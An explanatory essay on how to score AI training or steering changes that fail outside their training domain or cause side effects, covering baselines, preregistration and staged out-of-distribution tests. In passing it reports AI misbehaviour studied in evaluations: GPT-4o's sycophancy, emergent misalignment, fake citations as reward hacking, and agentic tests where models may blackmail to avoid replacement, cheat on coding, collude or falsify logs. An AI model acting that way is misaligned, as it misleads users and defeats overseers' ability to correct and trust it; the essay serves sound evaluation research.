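# Scoring AI interventions that fail outside their training domain or cause side effects

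## The scoring problem and the terms it needs

Developers rarely leave a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as it was after its first training. They train it further on examples of better answers, put standing instructions in front of every conversation, or alter the numbers inside the network while it runs. They usually want to change one behaviour, for example to reduce false statements or flattery. When they test the change, the results are often mixed. The behaviour may improve only on questions like those in the training data, or it may improve everywhere while something else gets worse. An evaluation normally leads with one main result, and it is not obvious what that result should be when a change has done well in one place and badly in another.

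OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results on the company's standing test sets generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. It started withdrawing it four days after the rollout began, because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company's first statement,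 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had noted that desirable qualities such as supportiveness "can have unintended side effects".

### The terms

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A company runs a homework assistant that agrees when a pupil proposes a wrong answer.

An *intervention* is a change made to a model to alter its behaviour. It can be made by training, prompting, steering (changing the network's internal signals at run time) or editing (rewriting particular things the model has stored). Here the company trains the assistant on a few thousand arithmetic conversations in which the pupil gets a sum wrong and the assistant politely corrects it. A *behavioural evaluation* is a test that scores what a model does or says in set situations. The company might write 200 new conversations in which the pupil makes a mistake and count how often the assistant corrects the pupil.

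That count means little without a *baseline*, a comparison model that lacks the intervention and is otherwise as similar as possible. The natural choice is the assistant as it was before the extra training, given the same 200 conversations. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the base model and the intervention model the same prompts and sampling settings, so that a difference in the answers reflects the intervention and not the context.

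The *training domain* is the kind of situation the developers built or trained the intervention on, in this case arithmetic. Tests from it are "in-distribution". A *held-out domain* is a kind of situation the developers did not use to build or tune the intervention, and tests from it are "out-of-distribution". In this case, the pupil is wrong about how much of a painkiller is safe to take. Tuning includes using test results to choose between methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, and hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further. As they point out, this made it validation data for that choice, and their real test was a separate audit that they had not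 used to select anything.

A *side effect* is a change from the baseline in any behaviour or ability that the developers did not mean to alter. It can be good or bad. The homework assistant may get better at sums, or it may start contradicting pupils who are right. The *primary result* is the outcome that the developers choose in advance to test their main claim. For example, the company could state before any testing that its claim depends on the correction rate on medicine questions.

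These categories depend on the developer's purpose. The same change in a new domain can be an intended success or an unwanted side effect, and measuring the change doesn't show which it is. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a model to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. They wanted the harm to stay inside medicine, so any spread was a side effect. One of the two best methods they compared for containing it was a KL penalty, which penalizes the model during training when its answers to a set of reference prompts drift from those of the original model. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) used training data that mixed a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as a general turn towards harmful answers, and they wanted the first to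 spread. Over nine such setups, the KL penalty did worst of the four established methods they tried. The two groups also used different models and reference data, so purpose may not explain the whole reversal. Still, Riché and colleagues argue that a method that holds back all generalization looks strong in any experiment where nobody wants generalization.

### Notation

Azarbal and colleagues state the problem formally. They write $T$ for the distribution of tasks the model should learn, such as a set of maths problems, and $G$ for a distribution outside that domain, and they split each into a training part and a test part. They use separate scoring functions for the task, capability and alignment, with higher scores for better performance. The aim is a model that does well on three objectives at once: task performance, capability generalization and aligned generalization.

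Their second experiment shows why one number for $G$ would not do. They trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of the examples a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. The trained model got better at these problems and also at remainder calculations, which the data never explicitly mentioned. It also became readier to confirm false claims, about divisors and other mathematics, and to a smaller degree about capital cities and medicine, even where it had shown that it knew the right answer. Outside the training domain, then, ability rose and honesty fell. (In their plots the group merges task performance and capability generalization on one axis for readability, while saying that the distinction is important.)

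A slightly finer notation covers the cases that come up in practice. Let $M_0$ be the baseline and $M_1$ the model with the intervention. Let $s_D(M)$ be the score of model $M$ on the target behaviour in domain $D$. With $T$ as the training domain and $H_1, \dots, H_J$ as the held-out domains, the *target effects* are

$$E_T = s_T(M_1) - s_T(M_0), \qquad E_{H_j} = s_{H_j}(M_1) - s_{H_j}(M_0).$$

For each of $K$ other behaviours or abilities, with score $q_k$, the side effect is

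$$D_k = q_k(M_1) - q_k(M_0).$$

If the old homework assistant corrects 40% of wrong sums and the new one corrects 70%, $E_T$ is +30 percentage points. If the old one agrees with 95% of correct pupils and the new one with 65%, the $D_k$ for that behavior is −30 percentage points. *Retention*, $E_{H_j}/E_T$, is the share of the training-domain gain that carries over to a held-out domain. It makes sense only when $E_T$ is clearly above zero.

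Higher scores are always better here, so a negative difference always means harm. Some measures must be converted to fit this convention. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, replace the success rate of attacks on a model with one minus that rate, and a bias score, for which zero is ideal, with the negative of its absolute value. They also subtract in the opposite order, baseline minus steered model, so a positive side-effect figure in their tables corresponds to a negative $D_k$ here.

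The list of $D_k$ covers only what its makers foresaw. Pope and colleagues note that fixed benchmarks score models along axes chosen beforehand, so they are poor at detecting unexpected changes. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so that $D_k$ was missing from its list.

### Two outcomes that one average can merge

An intervention can fail in two ways. Its effect may not carry over outside the training domain, so that $E_T$ is large but the $E_{H_j}$ are near zero. Or the effect may carry over well, but some side effect $D_k$ is badly negative. Suppose the homework company tries two versions of its training, A and B. The figures are invented.

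| Change from baseline, in percentage points | Training A | Training B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects wrong sums (training domain) | +30 | +30 |
| Corrects wrong claims about medicine (held-out domain) | 0 | +30 |
| Agrees with pupils who are right (side-effect measure) | 0 | −30 |
| Average of the three | +10 | +10 |

The company could put version A into an arithmetic tutor without harm, though it would have gained nothing for questions about medicine. It could not assume the same of version B, because a model that had merely learned to say "no" more often, without getting better at telling when a pupil is wrong, would produce exactly that column. Yet both versions have the same average. The average also depends on how many tests of each kind are in the set. If history were added as a second held-out domain, with the same pattern as medicine, A would drop to +7.5 and B would rise to +15, although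 neither model had changed.

Something close to this happened when Yang and colleagues compared methods for making a small model, Gemma-2-2B-it, work a given concept into its answers. English prompts were the training domain, and Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts were held out. They computed retention from a composite score that combines expression of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. Retention was 0.68 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.66 for ReFT-r1, a learned adjustment to the model's internal signals. Both methods lost about a third, but plainly for different reasons. With fine-tuning, the gain in concept expression shrank from 1.17 in English to 0.88 in the other languages, on a two-point scale, while the losses in relevance and fluency hardly changed. With ReFT-r1, the gain held, at 0.68 in English and 0.67 elsewhere, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.32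 to 0.56 and the loss of fluency from 0.21 to 0.40. The comparison is rough, since the fine-tuning figures rest on 13 concepts and the ReFT-r1 figures on 50.

A good score in the training domain does not predict whether an intervention will fail elsewhere or cause side effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models generalized to different values depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on earlier. A larger effect on the target behaviour can also come with larger side effects. The benchmark study *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests steering methods with and without a filter that rejects settings which shift the model's outputs too far. Without the filter, the methods had more effect on refusal and hallucination, but often caused more than twice as much unintended change in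 other safety behaviours.

Measuring only harm does not solve the scoring problem. Riché and colleagues observe that a developer can prevent every bad side effect of training by setting the learning rate to zero, but the model then learns nothing. Every $D_k$ would be zero, and so would $E_T$. They therefore plot the wanted and unwanted traits on separate axes.

### The candidate answers

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a summary of how a model responds across a whole family of tasks. A claim about a model therefore needs both a task family and a rule for aggregating the outcomes. The paper's examples of such rules are the worst case and the full profile, which gives one expected score per task. Evaluators of interventions can choose from at least five rules.

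- Count the narrow success and footnote the rest. The developers set out to change a behaviour in the training domain and they changed it; the other findings qualify the claim without overturning it.
- Count the whole as a failure. An intervention that stops working outside its training domain, or that damages something else, has not done what people would want it for.
- Average. A formula turns all the measurements into one composite score, so that a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another.
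- Require the intervention to meet every limit. The developers fix beforehand how much gain they need and how much worsening they will accept on each side-effect measure, and a single breach is enough to fail.
- Report the measurements separately. Target effects and side effects stand next to each other, and readers weigh them for their own purposes.

The narrow count gives both versions in the invented table +30, and the strict count fails both. If the limits are a gain of at least 10 points on medicine and a loss of at most 5 points in agreement with correct pupils, both versions fail, A on medicine and B on agreement. Separate reporting keeps the two columns apart but gives the company no verdict.

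None of these rules reduces the amount of testing needed. Wu and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about how the domains relate, the number of test queries must grow in proportion to the number of domains, even if the evaluator only wants the score in the worst one. When the domains overlap enough, a shared set of test items can greatly reduce this number.

Researchers also mix the rules within a single study. Chen and colleagues rank their agents' methods by a composite score over several safety benchmarks, disqualify any method that fails a check on general abilities, "whatever its score", and report the held-out benchmark separately. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten bad behaviours. A human idea that fails the ability check scores zero, though the chart also marks what it would have scored on safety alone. On three of the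 seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. This left the agents no human score to beat, so the group had to use another measure, such as the safety score alone. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea across all seven behaviours, and 8.6 hours across the other four.

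## Fixing the claim and the main outcome before the test

The five scoring rules can lead to different verdicts on the same results, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can often choose the verdict too. The homework company's version A gained 30 points on arithmetic and nothing on medicine. If the company claims after seeing this that its training "corrects arithmetic mistakes", the claim is true, but readers can't tell that the company had aimed to correct mistakes in general. With version B, the company could lead with the 30-point gain on medicine and mention in an appendix that the assistant now agrees less often with pupils who are right.

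In an editorial on research templates, Mellor, Corker and Whaley count outcome switching (replacing the planned outcome with another) and unreported results among the most important distortions in evaluations of healthcare interventions. The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. Analyses in the record are called "confirmatory", and later additions are called "exploratory". Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though several studies from 2026 use it.

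*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) kept legal questions in its primary analysis, although the researchers had expected to leave them out. In an earlier phase, they had excluded between 64% and 91% of the legal answers as unusable, but a new scoring step cut that to between 2% and 5%. One of their five registered tests also concerned the legal domain, so leaving it out would have deleted a hypothesis just before they read the result.

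### The scope of the claim

"This training fixes one jailbreak" and "this training makes the model more honest" need very different evidence. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.) For the first claim, it may be enough to test new wordings of the same jailbreak and check that the model still answers ordinary requests. The second claim covers many subjects and many reasons for lying, and a failure in any of them counts against it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a more abstract inference from a test score depends on stronger conditions, so it can be undermined in more ways.

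A narrow claim is acceptable if it was narrow from the start and the paper's title is narrow too. But researchers often broaden their claims. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation generalize from a finding about particular models to "AI" as a class.

The scope should also name the model and the language. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a small multilingual model on harmless instructions and measured how often an automatic safety classifier flagged its answers to harmful requests. The rate rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English. A team that had registered only the English rate would have found no side effect on that measure.

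If a claim covers several domains, the record should say how many of them must show the effect. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) required an effect in at least 30% of trials in at least three of five domains. The effect was concentrated in one domain, and the paper reports the test as failed. A later test with redesigned items found the effect in four of five domains, but in a condition where the model had only a table. The original criterion had specified a condition where the model had tools, and there the effect shrank to two specific pairs of items. Readers can spot the change of condition only because the original criterion is on record.

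### What to write down

Besides the scope, the record needs to list the domains within that scope, the side-effect measures, the rule for combining them, and what will count as success, failure or no verdict.

The rule for combining results includes weights, even when it looks like a plain average. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tests ways to stop a model's reasoning early on three sets of mathematics problems. The development sets held 100, 8 and 6 problems per run, so pooling all the problems would have let the largest set decide the result. The researchers fixed an equal weight for each combination of model, problem set and run.

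Small scoring decisions can also change a verdict. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out medical information, the registered plan excluded empty answers and averaged the rest by scenario. The actual analysis scored individual answers and counted GPT-5.2's empty ones as harmful. Under the registered scoring, only five of the six models pass the test for the predicted harm, and GPT-5.2 fails. The paper prints the planned and actual analyses side by side, which is the right way to handle a deviation. The plan also specified an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword-based detector, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

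Evaluators can write their conclusions in advance. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers stored a sentence for each possible outcome, including failure, before they measured anything. All three first-stage tests failed, and the researchers then followed the plan they had prepared for failure.

"No verdict" applies to tests that could not have settled the question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concerns models that become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Before training anything, the researchers ran a model already known to be misaligned through their whole test. If it had given misaligned answers less than 15% of the time, they would have stopped, because a rate that low would have left too little room to show a strong reduction.

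### A sample entry

This is how the homework company could register its training. All details are invented, and the limits of 10 and 5 points are placeholders.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | We fine-tune the assistant on 3,000 arithmetic conversations in which it politely corrects a wrong answer. We train three copies with different random seeds. |
| Baseline | The same assistant before this training, with the same standing instructions and sampling settings. |
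| Claim | "The training makes the assistant correct pupils' mistakes in subjects outside arithmetic." |
| Scope | This model version, in short English conversations. We claim nothing about other models, other languages or long conversations. |
| Pilot history | We tried four data mixtures and two sets of instructions, and compared them on arithmetic and geography. Geography is therefore not a held-out domain. |
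| Held-out domains | Medicine, history and grammar, with 400 new conversations each. Nobody on the training team has seen them. |
| Primary result | The change in correction rate in each held-out domain, averaged over the three copies. We do not average across domains. |
| Side-effect measures | Agreement with pupils who are right (600 conversations), accuracy on 1,000 general exam questions, and the share of 600 harmless requests that the assistant answers. |
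| Scoring | A named version of a judge model, with a fixed prompt, scores every conversation. Two teachers who do not know which model wrote an answer check 200 of them. |
| Invalid answers | We rerun technical errors once. An empty answer counts as a failure to correct, agree or answer. |
| Combining rule | All six conditions (three gains, three side effects) must hold. A gain cannot make up for a loss. |
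| Success | The 95% interval lies wholly above +10 points for every gain and wholly above −5 points for every side effect. |
| Failure | At least one interval lies wholly below its limit. |
| No verdict | Any other pattern. Also, whatever the intervals show, if the judge agrees with the teachers on fewer than 90% of the checked answers, or if the baseline already corrects more than 85% of mistakes in a held-out domain. |
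| Unlisted findings | We report them next to the primary result, marked "exploratory", and retest any harmful one on new conversations. |
| Record | We lodge this entry in a public registry before the first held-out test and list every later deviation in a table. |

Versions A and B both fail under this entry, as they did under the earlier, simpler limits, but A's zero gain on medicine counts as a failure only because the test is large enough. With 400 conversations and a correction rate near 40%, the 95% interval around a gain of zero runs from about −7 to +7 points, wholly below 10. With 100 conversations it would run from about −14 to +14, which includes 10, so version A would get "no verdict". The record should include the number of conversations because an evaluator could avoid a failure by running a small test. The company can still report version A's arithmetic gain as a secondary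 result. If it wants to lead with arithmetic, it should register that narrower claim and test it on new conversations.

### Vaccaro's template and the 2,430 specifications

Several fields in the sample follow a template that Vaccaro proposed in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The paper mainly covers experiments that use language models as participants, for example in economic games, but tests of interventions involve most of the same choices. Researchers using the template record the exact model version, generation settings, token and retry limits, and the full text of every prompt. They also specify the primary outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If another model does the scoring, they fix its version and prompt too.

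Two of the demands go beyond ordinary preregistration. Researchers must disclose their pilot history, such as how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. And if they plan to check a result across several prompts or models, they must list every variant beforehand and report every one afterwards, including those that did not support the result. In Vaccaro's example, a study that commits to three models and reports all three gives much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that worked.

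The template allows adjustments. In a staged plan, for instance, researchers can specify that they will switch to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy is above 90%. They have to write that rule before they see the pilot data.

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The simulation covered 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three kinds of system prompt, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring "across three models from different families"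 and leave out the many specifications that showed something else.

Not all of that spread is arbitrary. Nine models may really differ in how they respond to anchors, and an effect may depend on the question. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. But a developer testing an intervention has the same freedom, and usually has a stake in the result.

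### Registering against the next model

Preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist yet. But with a language model that is already public, a researcher can run the experiment in private, find the prompt that gives the desired result, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration.

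They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed the true share was zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four providers. A result counted as manipulated if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, 17 of the 23 manipulated results in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of the 44 in the diet task (72.7%) did not recur.

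Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. A researcher who registers strategically, for instance by choosing the configuration with the most extreme result so far, is somewhat more likely to reproduce a false effect, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of such attempts. Real effects that the group built into the diet data survived the change of model about as well as a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

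The 73% needs careful interpretation because roughly a quarter of all valid results in the diet task crossed the 53% line, so a configuration picked blindly would also miss it about three times in four. Most of the protection in that task comes from allowing the researcher only one try. In the review task, only about 12% of all results crossed the line, but 26% of the manipulated ones crossed it again on the next model, so some manipulations persisted. Thomas and colleagues also argue against simply waiting for a newer model without registering, because four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that gave a false result.

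For interventions, the protocol suits claims about a method, such as "this prompt reduces flattery in chat models". It cannot test a claim that one particular model is now safe, because the next release is a different model. A test of that claim has to use unseen conversations instead.

### Objections

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a flattering result. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat the final version but can't see the versions that the researchers tried and dropped.

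A more serious worry is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards, or register many plans in private and publish the one that worked. Vaccaro's answer to the first is the pilot history. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries make the second harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and the Open Science Framework makes entries public after an embargo. These measures don't stop someone who is determined to lie. Someone outside the project also needs to be able to confirm the plan's date. Readers can use the digital fingerprint of the plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) to check that nobody has altered their copy, but the paper acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records when the plan was frozen.

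Researchers also depart from their plans. A PLOS blog post describes a review of preregistered psychology studies. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only 3 of those disclosed it. Five left out some of the planned analyses. Preregistration therefore seems to work only if somebody compares the paper with the plan.

A registered plan can be very useful when a reader compares it with the paper. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, registered the hypothesis that OpenAI's new forecasting method would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming no change from the previous model. The paper reports that the registered test did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66). But its opening figure emphasises the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the method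 forecast better in 8 of 11 comparisons. Nobody can identify these kinds before release, because the selection depends on the outcome being forecast.

Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a whole set of prompts, models and settings, with a rule for summarizing the results, such as taking the worst case. That takes more work, but it suits interventions well because a claim of broad improvement is already a claim about many settings. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Maziarz argues that if journals reward results that differ from the literature, teams will register designs unlike the published ones, and careful registered studies will contradict each other. Registering more settings does not fix this problem. Agreeing on shared test domains would help more than stricter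 registration.

### Side effects that nobody foresaw

The last objection is that a fixed plan would discourage unexpected findings, and unforeseen side effects are among the most important of these. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore, provided they label the result as exploratory and, where it matters, confirm it in a separate registered study.

Evaluators should label an unforeseen side effect as exploratory but still report it next to the primary result, noting how they found it and how many behaviours they examined. Readers need that number because testing 100 unchanged behaviours at the usual 5% significance level will produce about five false alarms. For the same reason, the registered verdict should stand until a test on fresh prompts confirms or rules out the suspected harm. The developer can delay a release without waiting for that test. The misgivings that OpenAI's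 expert testers had about GPT-4o were exploratory evidence of this kind, and they turned out to be right.

Nikkumbh and colleagues handled such findings well. Their registered result was that flagged answers rose more in Korean than in English. In checks marked as exploratory, the flag rate for Korean answers to harmless prompts also rose by 5.5 points, which suggests the classifier was reacting partly to the answers' new style. If that explains the whole 5.5 points, the Korean rise shrinks from 12.7 points to 7.2. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model wrote each answer, confirmed a rise but put it at about 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure. Both findings are in the abstract.

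## Choosing held-out domains and reading a failure to carry over

The homework company's plan lists medicine, history and grammar as held-out domains. The topics are new, but the tests otherwise resemble the training data, in which a pupil makes a mistake in a short chat and the assistant replies. Gains on all three would support a claim about other school subjects, but would be weak evidence about how the assistant behaves when it marks a folder of homework by itself. Evaluators have to choose how far out of distribution to test, and in which direction.

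### Five kinds of distance

The smallest change from training to test is in wording. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 prompt templates for its training task, including memos, letters and tables, and keeps ten more for testing. A model that fails on the ten has learned little beyond the phrasing of the training prompts.

A new topic is usually a larger change, and the choice of topic matters. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 harmless answers about situations where selection by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models about gender equality among people. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Scores on three broader safety benchmarks changed by less than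 two points, so those benchmarks alone would have missed the problem. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the test questions weakened the effect but did not remove it. Held-out topics should therefore include some where the trained behaviour would be wrong. For the homework assistant, one such topic is taste, because a pupil who prefers one poem to another has made no mistake to correct.

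The format of training data can matter even when its content stays the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies narrow training data that makes models broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers changed only the format of the data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers to the same test questions fell by 52.5% on average.

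Moving from chat to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many turns, is a bigger step. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) lists four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. An agent receives long, messy inputs instead of short descriptions, can take many actions instead of choosing from a few options, interacts with an environment, and processes information differently internally. Gringras cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that safety training failed to prevent emergent misalignment once models moved from chat to agentic settings.

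Even without tools, a model's answers about its rules can poorly predict its decisions. Baines and colleagues trained a model to assign ships to trade routes under an invented charter, and it followed the charter in 90% of test cases where profit favoured a different choice. In a second version, 2% of the final training examples favoured profit, and the rate fell to 13%. The two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in chat. Agentic tests also differ in what they change. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes a change of the whole domain from changes in what users ask for, which tools exist and what the agent observes.

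Finally, a held-out domain can differ from the training domain in the kind of misconduct it tests. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal signals whether a statement was true. The classifiers worked across most domains but failed on sycophantic lies. This is a reason to test sycophancy separately from factual error, although the evidence is about internal signals rather than behaviour.

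People can misjudge all these distances. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

Li, Dai and colleagues ran test prompts through the original model and measured how far its internal signals were from the average for the training prompts. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answers were after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each network. The distance also didn't predict how rewording a prompt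 would change the answers. Evaluators can use it to check held-out domains they have already picked, but they probably can't use it to pick them.

### Arranging tests in steps

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 64 programming problems and tested how far the training carried over using four further tests, each sharing less with those problems than the one before. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own solutions and gets a reward when they pass. To keep the comparison fair, they chose versions of the model that solved about 70% of the training problems under either method.

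| Test | Gain from supervised fine-tuning, in points | Gain from reinforcement learning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, different programming language | +20 | +38 |
| Same underlying task, new story | 0 | +14 |
| Different problem, same family of algorithms | −6 | +8 |
| Unrelated programming problem | −2 | +12 |

The average gain from supervised fine-tuning is +3 points, which isn't representative of any of the four tests. The gain from reinforcement learning is larger at the last step than at the one before it. With 64 problems per step this may be noise, but evaluators shouldn't assume that an intervention that passes one step would also pass the earlier ones.

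For the homework assistant, a series could look like this. Each step keeps the earlier changes and adds one.

| Step | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wording | Arithmetic mistakes in phrasings that the training data lacked |
| 2 | Topic | Mistakes about medicine or history |
| 3 | Format | A factual mistake inside an essay that the pupil wants polished |
| 4 | Chat to agentic task | The assistant marks a folder of such essays, using file and grade-book tools |
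| 5 | Kind of misconduct | While marking, the assistant discovers its own earlier mistake and could hide it |

If the gain disappears at step 3, the essay format is the likely cause. The company can check this by putting arithmetic mistakes into essays, which changes the format but not the topic. Each step also needs at least two domains, because a single domain may be unusual in a way unrelated to distance.

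The scope of the registered claim determines which steps belong in the primary result. The company claimed that its training works "in subjects outside arithmetic", in short conversations, so the result at step 2 decides whether the claim holds. A failure at step 4 would not refute the claim, but the company should still report that failure, because customers may want to use the assistant for marking.

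### Keeping held-out tests out of tuning

Developers must not use a held-out test to tune the intervention. Tuning covers every choice the test results influence, including the training data mixture, the length of training, the strength of a steering signal, the wording of a prompt, and which of several trained copies to release. It also covers reading the failed answers and writing new training examples to fix them.

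This rule is easiest to follow with two sets of domains at each step. Developers can look at one set as often as they like, and somebody outside the team keeps the other until the intervention is final. If the team uses a domain from the second set to make a choice, that domain becomes development data, like Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark, and the team needs a new one. Developers with enough money can also retrain several times, leaving out a different domain each time.

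The report should also state which stage of training a domain was held out from. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the final training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, but the documents the models had read earlier described all seven and included worked examples of the other two. Reading these documents instead of unrelated text raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank in both models when the group replaced the worked examples with descriptions of equal length, so part of the apparent generalization came from examples of the tested behaviour.

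### OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining

A large language model is first pretrained on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. Next comes *midtraining*, which developers can use to add documents on a chosen subject. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and solve problems. Alignment midtraining adds documents about how AIs should or do behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) supported the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about misbehaving AIs learns to predict that AIs misbehave, and then misbehaves itself. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated roughly 2,800 documents showing aligned AIs in similar situations and roughly 2,800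 showing misaligned ones. They generated none for another 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

When about 1% of the training text described well-behaved AIs, the models chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article questions, down from 45%. On the textbook questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so nearly the whole effect carried over. But the two sets of questions were similar, with the same two-option format and similar risks. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate on the article questions to 51% but left the textbook rate at 40%.

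OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which Korbak, Raymond and colleagues published in March 2026, covers longer steps. They made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One was trained on about 340 million tokens (word pieces) of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another was trained on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training. The three versions scored about equally on tests of general ability, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the other results.

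| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Article questions, close to the documents | Clear differences in the expected order: good documents, no documents, bad documents |
| Textbook questions, slightly farther away | A smaller difference |
| Seven chat tests | Both document-trained models match or beat the model without documents, with no consistent difference between the two |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference between the three averages |

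The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had selected because they tend to elicit deception, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In the agentic tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. Results varied across the agentic tests. The model with the good documents did best on two of them, about collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one about checking long documents.

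The article questions make the results farther from the training domain easier to interpret. They show that the documents had an effect and that some of it survived the reasoning training. Without them, the agentic result could have meant that the midtraining had failed. However, all three models scored much higher on these questions than Tice and colleagues' models had, so there was less room for improvement than in the earlier study. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. They cover one model and one set of documents, and 340 million tokens may be too few.

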